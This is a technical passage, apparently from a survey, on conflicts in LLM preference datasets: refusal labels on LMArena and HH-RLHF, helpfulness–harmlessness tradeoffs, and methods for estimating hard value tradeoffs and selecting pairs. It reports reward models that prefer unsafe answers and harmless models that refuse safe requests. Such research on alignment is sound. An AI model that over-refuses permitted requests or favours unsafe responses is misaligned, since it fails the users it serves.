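Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, hold in almost every dataset, while others reverse from one dataset to the next. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 10,000 random response pairs from each of five datasets for the same 12 features. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

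The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. Annotators in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF favour responses that refuse harmful requests, whereas LMArena's users vote against refusals more strongly than against anything else on its list. They also vote against responses that avoid sexual content, even after the researchers remove every pair with an explicit refusal. In the Tulu 3 data, the labels tend to favour fulfilling requests that break content guidelines.

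Developers often mix such datasets, which can combine opposite labels. In the table, the refusing response wins about 57% of the time in HH-RLHF and 34.5% in LMArena. If a developer mixed equal numbers of these pairs and a reward model treated them all alike, refusals would win about 46% of the time. That implies a reward difference of −0.17, close to a tie, whereas the separate datasets imply +0.28 and −0.64. The conflict may be milder in practice because a reward model also takes the prompt as input. A model could learn to refuse the HH-RLHF prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harm, yet write the crude or erotic fiction requested in many of the strongest LMArena examples.

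Annotators may also choose between two responses for reasons that have little to do with the value on which they differ. Community Alignment's annotators strongly disfavoured responses about sustainability, yet 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. They were probably rejecting irrelevant lectures. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the rejected response urged renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Another user wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to mark down sustainability where the topic is relevant, such as in a question about energy policy.

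Community Alignment also has enough labels per person to show how much annotators differ. Movva and colleagues let β vary between annotators along a bell curve, whose standard deviation measures how divisive a feature is. Although the dataset was built for diverse values, the most divisive feature by far was one of form, the use of prose instead of lists, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, against the general trend. For sustainability, the mean was −0.28 and the standard deviation 0.22, so by the same reasoning about 10% of annotators would favour the greener response. Some of the disagreement over values looks genuine, because reactions to sustainability and spiritual reflections varied with annotators' politics, and reactions to advice that respects authority varied by country.

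### Relabelling refusals on LMArena

Because each feature has a value for every pair, developers can find the pairs behind an unwanted preference and relabel them. Movva and colleagues tried this with LMArena's preference against refusals. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the original data, then trained others after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest.

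On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model test, guessing would score 25%. The model trained on the original labels scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Reversing 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2%, while accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The two LMArena releases used in the experiment hold about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small part of the data had a large effect on how the reward model treats refusals. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot trained with them would change.

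Reversing a label also does not always correct a mistake. The researchers describe the original votes as misaligned, and some of the chosen responses were plainly objectionable. But in one of their examples, the refused request was for a comic script about a cartoon character with indigestion, which many people would consider tasteless but harmless. The user presumably wanted the script written, so reversing the label on pairs like this replaces the user's judgement about when to refuse with the researchers' own.

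The same choice affects chatbot rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the 1,000 labels reversed, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

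## Finding pairs in which two goals point to different answers

A refusal is often the safest response to a request and also the least helpful. A single label records only which response won overall, so it doesn't show this conflict. Some datasets have a separate label for each goal, which makes it easy to find the pairs in which the goals favor different responses.

### Counting conflicting labels

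Suppose an annotator labels five pairs from earlier examples twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and must pick a response each time.

| Pair | More helpful | More harmless | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of 80: 12 (A) or 95 (B) | A | A | No |
| Wine stain: list (A) or paragraph (B) | A | A | No |
| Poisonous gas: quantities (A) or refusal (B) | A | B | Yes |
| Kitten: Smoky (A) or Pebble (B) | B | A | Yes |
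| Dementia: truth (A) or comforting story (B) | A | A | No |

The two goals favor different answers in two of the five pairs, but neither pair is a hard tradeoff. Most people would quickly choose an answer in the gas pair, and the annotator picked between the kitten names at random. The count also leaves out the one hard tradeoff, the dementia pair, because this annotator thought the truthful answer was better on both labeled goals.

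With more than two goals, a pair conflicts if response A is better on at least one goal and response B is better on at least one other. Some datasets score each response separately instead of comparing the two. For these, let d_k be response A's score on goal k minus response B's. The pair conflicts if at least one d_k is positive and at least one is negative. A goal on which the responses tie does not conflict with any other goal.

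Adding a goal can create conflicts but never remove them, so the share of pairs with conflicts isn't directly comparable across different numbers of goals. If the labels for K goals were as unrelated as coin flips, they would conflict on 1 − 2^(1−K) of pairs, which is 50% for two goals, 87.5% for four and 94% for five. *STAGE* (2026) used 15 goals and tried keeping only pairs whose chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one on every goal. This filter and some sampling limits left fewer than 2,000 training pairs from 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each.

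### Published shares

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted conflicts in the original labels of two datasets. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took prompts from three datasets, but used language models to write new responses and reward models to label them.

| Source of prompts | Goals | Responses | Labels from | Conflicting pairs |
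|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 10K release | 2 | Original | People | 53.83% |
| HelpSteer | 3, 4 and 5 | Original | People | 11.86%, 15.89% and 17.94% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | New | Reward models | 50–60% |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | New | Reward models | 29–44% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | New | Reward models | 58–80% |

Li and colleagues call their two-goal dataset BeaverTails, after a related collection of safety questions, but the files they link to are an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 10,000 pairs. People and AI jointly labeled the later, much larger release. No one seems to have published the share of pairs in that release for which the two goals favor different answers, but anyone with the files could compute it by comparing two columns.

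HelpSteer here means the original dataset, not HelpSteer2. Li and colleagues don't specify which attributes they used for the three-goal and four-goal counts, or how they treated ties. If tied pairs stayed in the total, they would have lowered the shares. They also mention 582 conflicting pairs in a HelpSteer training set of 970. That is exactly 60%, the proportion in one of the mixtures they built for an experiment, so it probably doesn't show how often conflicts occur naturally in HelpSteer.

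The shares from Vu and colleagues also aren't natural rates, because they selected pairs by how much a new label should change the model. This rule favours conflicts, since a model can't already match both labels on a conflicting pair. Reward models also give fine-grained scores that almost never tie. Both facts help explain why the share for HelpSteer's five attributes is 17.94% in one study and at least 58% in the other.

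The 29–44% range therefore can't replace a count from the original UltraFeedback data, and no such count seems to have been published. A researcher could get one by applying the d_k rule to GPT-4's four ratings of each response.

Unrelated labels would conflict on 50% of pairs, so the 53.83% figure is not evidence of strong opposition between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a similar case. Two reward models, one for the quality of a summary and one for its faithfulness to the original text, ordered 43.6% of response pairs the same way and conflicted on 56.4%. The paper lists this as a task on which the goals barely conflict.

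### Separate and joint labels

HH-RLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but its original labels don't show how many pairs put the two in conflict, because each pair is labeled for only one goal. Bai and colleagues collected the two kinds of comparison in separate conversations. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* response, which the dataset treats as the rejected one.

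*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how Siththaranjan and colleagues later added the missing labels. It calls the additions "inconsistent" samples because the goal used for judging doesn't match the type of prompt, but the two goals may still favor the same answer. Any count based on the added labels would also depend partly on who or what supplied them.

Annotators seem to agree more often when they label each goal separately than when they give a single overall verdict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one combined preference. Someone making a combined judgement must also decide how much each goal matters, and people may weigh the goals differently.

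These agreement rates can also be used to estimate how many conflicts could be labelling mistakes. If every pair has a correct label for each goal and annotators make mistakes independently, agreement of 69.00% and 66.53% implies that about 19% of helpfulness labels and 21% of safety labels are wrong. The two labels would then differ on about 32% of pairs even if the goals never truly conflicted. Such errors move the measured share of conflicts towards 50%, whether the true share is higher or lower, so under the same assumptions a measured 53.83% would correspond to a true share of about 61%.

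Ji and colleagues collected both separate and combined labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and compared models trained on them. When they tuned a Llama 2 model with separate labels, it beat the untuned version in 87.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness. With combined labels, it won 84.3% and 88.6%. The difference can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the researchers also trained the model with separate labels using a different method, which limits harmfulness while raising helpfulness.

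### Conflicts that pose no choice between values

HelpSteer's five attributes are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In one pair from Vu and colleagues, the user wants a separate entry for each person in an office story. One response follows this format and scores higher on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The other merges people into groups and scores higher on complexity and verbosity. The labels conflict, but choosing the response that follows the instructions doesn't require anyone to give up something they value.

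A conflict between two attributes can depend on an arbitrary choice of which way to score one of them. If a short answer is correct and a long one is wrong, correctness and verbosity favour different responses. Scoring brevity instead of verbosity removes the conflict. A count of value tradeoffs should therefore leave out attributes that people want more of in some answers and less of in others.

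Pairs in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict also need sorting. The table shows three pairs from Vu and colleagues, with the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores on each goal. A positive gap means response A scored higher.

| Request | Response A | Response B | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US senator's home address | Gives an address | Declines | +10.09 | −45.38 |
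| Help with a phishing website | Declines and offers help with a lawful site | Declines and warns that phishing is a crime | +16.87 | −6.19 |
| A US senator's home address | Declines | Declines in nearly the same words | −0.25 | +2.69 |

Vu and colleagues call the first address pair a genuine tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, but most people would settle it at once, as they would the gas pair. In the phishing pair, both responses refuse, and the one that offers a lawful alternative is probably better for most readers. The last pair counts as a conflict only because of small differences in scoring. A helpfulness gap of 0.25 implies just a 56% chance that a judge would find response B more helpful.

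Requiring a minimum gap on each goal would remove near-ties like the last pair, but it would keep the address pair, which has the largest harmlessness gap in the table. PKU-SafeRLHF's other labels can help, since they mark each response as safe or unsafe and grade the severity of any harm. When one response is safe and the other is unsafe, the conflict is often easy to resolve, especially if the harm is severe. Hard tradeoffs are more likely to be found in conflicts between two safe responses, though many of these will be near-ties.

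The combined labels, which record annotators' overall judgments, can also show how hard a conflict was to settle. If annotators nearly always chose the safer response, they had little trouble deciding. An even split would be a reason to read the pair.

### What joint training costs

Suppose a developer trains one model on both labels of a conflicting pair, giving helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness 1 − w. If m is the margin in favour of the more helpful response, the loss is

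−w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m)

This loss is the same as if a share w of voters had chosen the more helpful response, so equal weights pull the margin to 0. The weights determine the result on such a pair, regardless of the text of the responses.

Li and colleagues trained models on equal-sized sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict lowered scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and with one method the 90% set left the model little better than before preference training. With fewer conflicts, though, changing the weights on the two goals did less to shift the model between them.

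In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared reward models trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. They trained each kind using six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and three random seeds, for 54 reward models in all. The table gives average accuracy on some of their tests, each of which compares a right response with a wrong one.

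| Test | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 96% | 16% | 94% |
| Rejecting a good answer to a slightly different request (LLMBar, neighbor) | 23% | 74% | 21% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0% | 96% | 42% |
| Refusing unsafe requests (XSTest) | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Answering safe requests that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 91% | 6% | 64% |

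The harmless model did better on tests with misleading answers, and Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that harmlessness training makes a model less likely to choose such answers. But it scored 16% on ordinary instructions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It may rate responses lower when they look eager to help, which improves its score only when those responses are wrong.

Averaged over all the tests, joint training lowered helpfulness by about one point compared with the helpful model, and harmlessness by about ten compared with the harmless one. The loss on dangerous requests is serious, but on XSTest the mixed model was the only one that distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. It averaged 75% across the two XSTest rows, while the specialists averaged close to 50% because one nearly always favours refusing and the other nearly always favours answering.

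Tanwar and Atanasova also report a retention score, which is the share of responses judged correctly by at least one specialist that the mixed model also judged correctly. It was 62% on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. This score overstates the loss from mixing. If one specialist always refused and the other never did, one of them would be right on every refusal question, so the mixed model would need perfect accuracy to retain everything.

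Their evidence from inside the models is more direct. About half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons specific to one goal lowered it by about a point or less. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. On harmlessness tests, activity from the two specialists usually shifted the mixed model in opposite directions, but on helpfulness tests there was almost no pattern.

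### Why another study found only mild tradeoffs

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used PKU-SafeRLHF to train chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each goal, they trained one DPO model on the original labels and another on the reversed labels. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector, a list of the changes that promote the goal. They then added both vectors to the starting model:

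θ_new = θ_base + η_helpful φ_helpful + η_harmless φ_harmless

Here θ is a model's parameters, φ is a preference vector and η is its strength. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. Helpfulness and harmlessness therefore required partly similar changes to the parameters, and varying the strengths revealed only what Liang and colleagues call mild tradeoffs.

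Part of the contrast with Tanwar and Atanasova comes from the data. In HH-RLHF, the harmless model was trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harm, so it had little chance to learn when it should answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for both goals apply to the same prompts and responses. The vectors' similarity may also mean that conflicts are rarer in the newer release than in the 10K one, or that pairs whose labels agree have more influence on training.

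The tests also differ in that a reward-model test with one answer and one refusal forces a choice between them, while a chat model writes its own response, so it can decline a request and still be useful. In the phishing example, the refusal that offered a lawful alternative scored far higher on helpfulness than the bare refusal and only somewhat lower on harmlessness. Liang and colleagues also averaged scores over hundreds of prompts, and an average tradeoff can be mild even if a few prompts have sharp conflicts.

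Their results still show some tradeoff between goals. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined vectors gave the highest helpfulness score of the five methods they compared, 2.00, but a harmlessness score of 3.25, while the best of the other methods scored 5.57. Adding vectors for two more goals, honesty and supportive counselling, lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67, though both stayed well above the starting model's.

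Writing a third response that is better on both goals can remove some conflicts. Li and colleagues had their models write and revise new responses to 2,500 prompts with conflicting pairs from the 10K release. For 2,102 of these prompts, the same models scored a new response above both originals on both goals. But separate reward models, on average, scored the new responses as more harmless than the originals and slightly less helpful than the originals that had won on helpfulness.

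## Estimating the share of hard tradeoffs in a dataset

Counting hard tradeoffs requires reading the pairs. Most datasets are too large to read in full, so the count has to come from a sample.

### Sampling, reading and weighting

The first step is to sort the pairs into groups by how much annotators disagreed and how large a reward model's margin is. If a dataset has only one label per pair, the groups have to be based on the margin alone. The next step is to draw a random sample from every group, including those where hard tradeoffs seem unlikely.

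Readers need written criteria before they start. Three questions cover the definition:

- Is either response so wrong, broken or off topic that the choice is easy?
- Which value does each response serve that the other gives up?
- Would thoughtful people who know the facts hesitate or disagree?

A pair counts as a hard tradeoff if the answer to the first question is no, the reader can name both values, and the answer to the third is yes. Two people should practise together, then read each pair without seeing its label, margin or group. When Obi and colleagues classified values in HH-RLHF, five researchers held several rounds of discussion and then independently coded the same 200 texts, reaching a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on hard tradeoffs will probably be lower, because the third question asks readers to predict other people's reactions.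 Collecting new votes on the sampled pairs could replace some of that guesswork.

Suppose two readers go through 100 pairs from each of four groups. The counts here are invented.

| Group | Share of dataset | Pairs read | Hard tradeoffs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree, large margin | 45% | 100 | 1 |
| Annotators agree, small margin | 20% | 100 | 3 |
| Annotators split, large margin | 20% | 100 | 12 |
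| Annotators split, small margin | 15% | 100 | 16 |

The readers found 32 hard tradeoffs in 400 pairs, or 8%, but this overstates the share because they read too many pairs from the small groups. If W is a group's share of the dataset and p is the share of hard tradeoffs in its sample, the weighted estimate is

Σ W p = 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.16 = 5.9%

With n pairs read per group, the standard error is

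√( Σ W² p(1 − p) / n ) = 1.0 percentage point

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4% to 8%. A plain random sample of 400 pairs would have given a margin of error of 2.3 points instead of 2.0, so grouping improves precision only a little here. It also gives the readers more hard tradeoffs to study.

This formula fails when a group has no hits, because it then treats the group's share as exactly zero. If the readers had found no hits in the first group, its true share could still be as high as 3.7%, which would be 1.7% of the whole dataset.

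### An estimate for MultiPref

No one seems to have applied this procedure to a public dataset, but published figures allow a rough estimate for MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues found that 39% of its pairs had diverging preferences, and that refusals over safety were a cause of disagreement in 16% of the diverging pairs they examined. Annotators therefore disagreed at least partly over safety in roughly 6% of all pairs (0.39 × 0.16).

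The 39% is based on about 10,000 pairs, so it is precise to about one percentage point. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 16%. If the 16% is 8 pairs out of 50, a Wilson interval, which suits small samples, puts the true share between 8% and 29%. Multiplying that range by 39% gives 3% to 11% of the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the percentages describe the 50 pairs on which they tested their list of causes or the first 100, which they used to write the list, so the sample may have been larger than 50. One of the percentages is 5%, which would be 2.5 pairs out of 50, so the figures may come from the first 100 pairs or be averages of the three readers' answers. With 100 pairs, the interval would be about 4% to 9.5%.

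Even a precise figure would only be a proxy for hard tradeoffs. It leaves out every other value, so it would not count the question about the father with dementia. It also excludes the 61% of pairs that did not diverge, although four people will sometimes agree by chance on a question that divides the public. If 5% of those pairs were hard tradeoffs, they would add three percentage points to the total.

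However, many disagreements over safety involve no hard choice. One response complied while the other refused in only 5% of the diverging pairs. If the readers applied their labels consistently, at least 11 of the 16 percentage points must come from other pairs, mostly ones in which both responses refuse in different ways. Choices between helping and refusing would then make up at most 2% of MultiPref. Two refusals can still differ in values, for instance if only one scolds the user, but many will differ only in wording.

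### The closest published count

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) came closer to counting value tradeoffs directly. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech", from an earlier project that had asked the public how an AI should behave. For each principle, they used GPT-4o to judge which of two responses followed it better, or whether neither clearly did. They ran this on 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

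They sorted the pairs into three classes. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either. Conflicts made up 15% to 20% of pairs. Li and colleagues found a much higher share, 53.83%, in an early PKU-SafeRLHF release, even with just two goals. The difference is probably in part because GPT-4o could set aside principles that didn't apply.

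The share of hard tradeoffs in these datasets is probably well below 15%, because some of the conflicts are minor. In one example, a user wants to find a rich man online to use for his money. One response gives cautious advice and does better on principles about helpfulness, harm and equality. The other suggests that the user spend their time differently, and does better on the principles against giving professional advice and against acting as if the AI had a human identity. Few readers would call this a hard choice. The list of 21 principles could also miss some hard tradeoffs, since none of them clearly sets honesty against kindness.

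The count also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. When the principles were in consensus, the human label in HH-RLHF still contradicted them 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, but some may reflect GPT-4o's mistakes or a value missing from the list of principles.

### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

An AI classifier can check a whole dataset for hard tradeoffs, but its raw count will usually be wrong. Two error rates matter: its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of other pairs it clears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

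true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 12% of pairs as hard tradeoffs, and that it flags 80% of the pairs that are hard tradeoffs and correctly leaves 93% of the rest unflagged. The true share is (0.12 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.93 − 1), or about 7%. In a set of 1,000 pairs, about 68 would be hard tradeoffs, and the classifier would flag 55 of them. It would also flag 65 of the other 932, so more than half of its 120 flags would be wrong.

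When hard tradeoffs are rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the classifier cleared 95% of the pairs without a hard tradeoff instead of 93%, the same 12% would imply a true share of 9.3%. At 90%, it would imply 2.9%. People have to measure specificity by reading pairs. If they read 200 pairs without a hard tradeoff and the classifier had cleared 186 of them, its true specificity could be anywhere from 89% to 96%. That uncertainty alone means the estimate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

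A weak classifier makes the problem worse. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. With sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so the correction multiplies any error in the flagged share by five.

The same paper also considers a method called PPI++, which starts from a hand count and uses the classifier only to adjust it:

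estimate = share in hand-read sample + λ × (flagged share in dataset − flagged share in sample)

If 7.5% of a random sample of hand-read pairs are hard tradeoffs, and the classifier flags 13% of the sample but 12% of the dataset, the sample probably contains slightly too many hard tradeoffs. Subtracting λ times the one-point difference adjusts for this, so a λ of 0.5 lowers the estimate to 7.0%. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and a value of 0 ignores the classifier. The hand-read pairs must come from the dataset being estimated. The Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse classifier error rates measured on other data, but only if those rates stay the same, and a classifier tested on requests for dangerous information may do much worse on family dilemmas.

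Small random samples contain few true cases for measuring sensitivity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated corrections with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels and true shares from 10% to 90%. Hard tradeoffs may well make up less than 10% of a dataset. If their true share were 7%, a random sample of 20 pairs would contain none almost a quarter of the time, and a sample of 200 would contain about 14.

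It may be simpler to treat the classifier's flag as another way to group pairs. In the example above, readers would find hard tradeoffs in about 46% of flagged pairs and 1.6% of the rest. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the dataset (12% and 88%) gives 7% again, without a separate estimate of the classifier's error rates.

### Asking whether raters are indifferent or torn

Readers must still decide whether people would hesitate over a pair, and the raters themselves are the best source on this. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who has several priorities and may be unable to reconcile them. Each priority has a weight and may favour response A or response B. Adding up the weighted support for each response gives two scores, s_A and s_B, from which they define

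valence = s_A + s_B

decisiveness = s_A − s_B

Valence measures how much is at stake for the person, and decisiveness measures how far one side outweighs the other. If valence is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If valence is above the threshold but decisiveness is small relative to it, the person is conflicted. Otherwise, the person prefers the response with the higher score. The table applies these rules to three earlier pairs, using invented scores. It sets the valence threshold at 0.25 and counts a preference only if decisiveness, ignoring its sign, is at least 25% of valence.

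| Pair | s_A | s_B | Valence | Decisiveness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten: Smoky (A) or Pebble (B) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Dementia: truth (A) or comforting story (B) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | Conflicted |
| Poisonous gas: quantities (A) or refusal (B) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.50 | Prefers refusal |

Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to Bradley-Terry when both thresholds are zero. The chance of choosing A then depends only on decisiveness, so valence, which separates the kitten names from the dementia pair, has no effect on the label.

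There is some evidence that people feel this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which each participant talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen participants, including one who said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult.

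The rest of their evidence comes from simulated people choosing between candidates with five features. When undecided, these people still had to choose, and did so by flipping a coin, following their top priority, or picking the candidate most like themselves. The weights learned from these choices were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Decisions based on those weights were nearly as good as the best ones on average, but in the worst case they lost 17% to 39% of the available value.

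Letting simulated people report indecision made the estimates of their priorities considerably more accurate. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 when people always chose an option and their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and 0.34 when the learning program discarded undecided answers. Separate buttons for indifference and conflict were hardly better than a single "undecided" button for learning priorities, but counting hard tradeoffs requires the two separate buttons. The simulated people reported their states fairly accurately, whereas real raters might click "undecided" to save effort.

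A rating form could offer four answers: "A is better", "B is better", "either would do", and "both have important advantages and I can't choose". Raters who pick the last one should name the advantages. This discourages them from picking it to save effort and shows readers which two values conflict.

People's behaviour can partly check whether a tradeoff is hard. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes ten scenarios that each set two values against each other, and counts how many participants changed their choice when the options appeared in a different order. Scenarios with more changes also had longer median response times, with a rank correlation of 0.84. People might change their minds just as often about a trivial choice, such as a kitten's name, but probably more quickly, so a slow, unstable choice is better evidence of conflict than an unstable choice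 alone.

AI raters are a poor substitute for human raters here because their answers vary less. In the scenarios where language models favored the same value as most people, 52% to 74% of people chose it, compared with 87% to 99% of the models' answers. Researchers who want a model to flag ambivalent choices could first test it on *CLASH*, a collection of 345 high-stakes dilemmas designed partly to study ambivalence.

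### How an estimate can go wrong

A dataset's creators may have removed a disproportionate number of hard tradeoffs before publishing it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed about 10% of the pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference because annotators disagreed too widely. If 30% of the removed pairs and 5% of the remaining pairs were hard tradeoffs, the original share would have been 7.5%, but a perfect count of the published file would give 5%.

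Readers will be unsure whether some pairs are hard tradeoffs, and a few doubtful pairs can change the estimate. In the four-group example, counting one more pair as a hard tradeoff adds 0.45 points if it is in the largest group, three times as much as in the smallest. Reporting one count without the doubtful pairs and one with them shows how much the estimate depends on these decisions.

*Duplicate prompts.* UltraFeedback has six pairs per prompt, and if one of them poses a hard tradeoff, the others are more likely to as well. Suppose 400 sampled pairs come from 100 prompts, four from each, and the correlation between pairs with the same prompt is 0.5. The variance of the estimated share is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it would be if the pairs were independent, so the estimate is only as precise as one from 160 independent pairs. Drawing one pair per prompt avoids this, but every prompt then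 counts equally, no matter how many pairs it has.

The calculation that gives 6% for MultiPref gives zero for HelpSteer2, or at most about 1.7% after allowing for the small sample. MultiPref's figure is therefore weak evidence of the share in datasets built from everyday requests.

Some values apply across many answers. For example, someone may want a chatbot to joke about politicians from every party or from none. Whether a joke about one politician is acceptable then depends on how the chatbot answers other prompts, which a single pair doesn't show. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from pairwise choices, no matter how many are collected, so even a perfect count of hard tradeoffs within pairs would miss them.

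## Selecting labelled pairs by difficulty

If only a few per cent of the pairs in a dataset pose hard tradeoffs, a developer might hope to get more out of it by training only on the difficult pairs. Several research groups have tested versions of this idea, and their advice conflicts. Nearly all of them define difficulty by a margin, so they disagree about pairs that a model scores almost equally or ranks against the label. Such pairs need not involve any choice between values.

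Qi and colleagues recommend the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues instead recommend easier pairs. So do Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, and Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*.

Other researchers take a middle course. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, compare a pair's current margin with a target. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the small-margin pairs but train on them differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate how much each pair helps a particular model. (This is not the team that studied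 diverging preferences.)

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Pairs kept | Data | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit reward gap | Lowest 10% | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow | Gemma 2B (reward model), Llama 8B (DPO) |
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | Easiest 50% or 60% | UltraFeedback, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | Four models, 7B to 9B (DPO) |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward-model margin, ignoring its sign | Largest 40% to 90% | HH-RLHF | Three models, 3B to 7B (reinforcement learning) |
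| Deng and colleagues | Reward-model and implicit margins combined | Highest 2,000 or 6,000 pairs | Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 3B to 14B (DPO) |
| Pang and colleagues | Difference between the dataset's own ratings | All, with the smallest used for SFT | UltraFeedback, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 7B to 8B (DPO, then SFT) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Estimated influence on held-out pairs | Middle 52% to 64% | UltraFeedback | Five models, 0.4B to 8B (DPO and a similar method) |

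B stands for billion parameters. Most of these studies report a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to another model's. The judge is usually a version of GPT-4. The most common test, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 prompts and compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the test also reports a length-controlled win rate.

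### The case for harder pairs

Qi and colleagues argue for selecting small-gap pairs because these pairs produce larger updates. They trained new models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps in each dataset. On Skywork, which has 77,000 pairs, scoring, selection and DPO training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs.

They report that reward models trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but their published scores support a weaker claim. RewardBench gives four category scores and a total, which makes 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Models trained on the selected pairs scored higher in 11 of them, while those trained on the full data had the higher total on three of the four datasets, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The method did better with DPO, where the selected pairs led to higher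 scores in seven of eight comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

In the same DPO experiments, a random 10% of the pairs also had a higher raw win rate than the full dataset on three of the four datasets, so beating the full dataset is weak evidence that selecting by difficulty helps. The small-gap pairs beat the random ones on all four, but only by 0.8 to 2.0 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so none of these differences is convincing alone, though their consistency is some evidence of a real effect.

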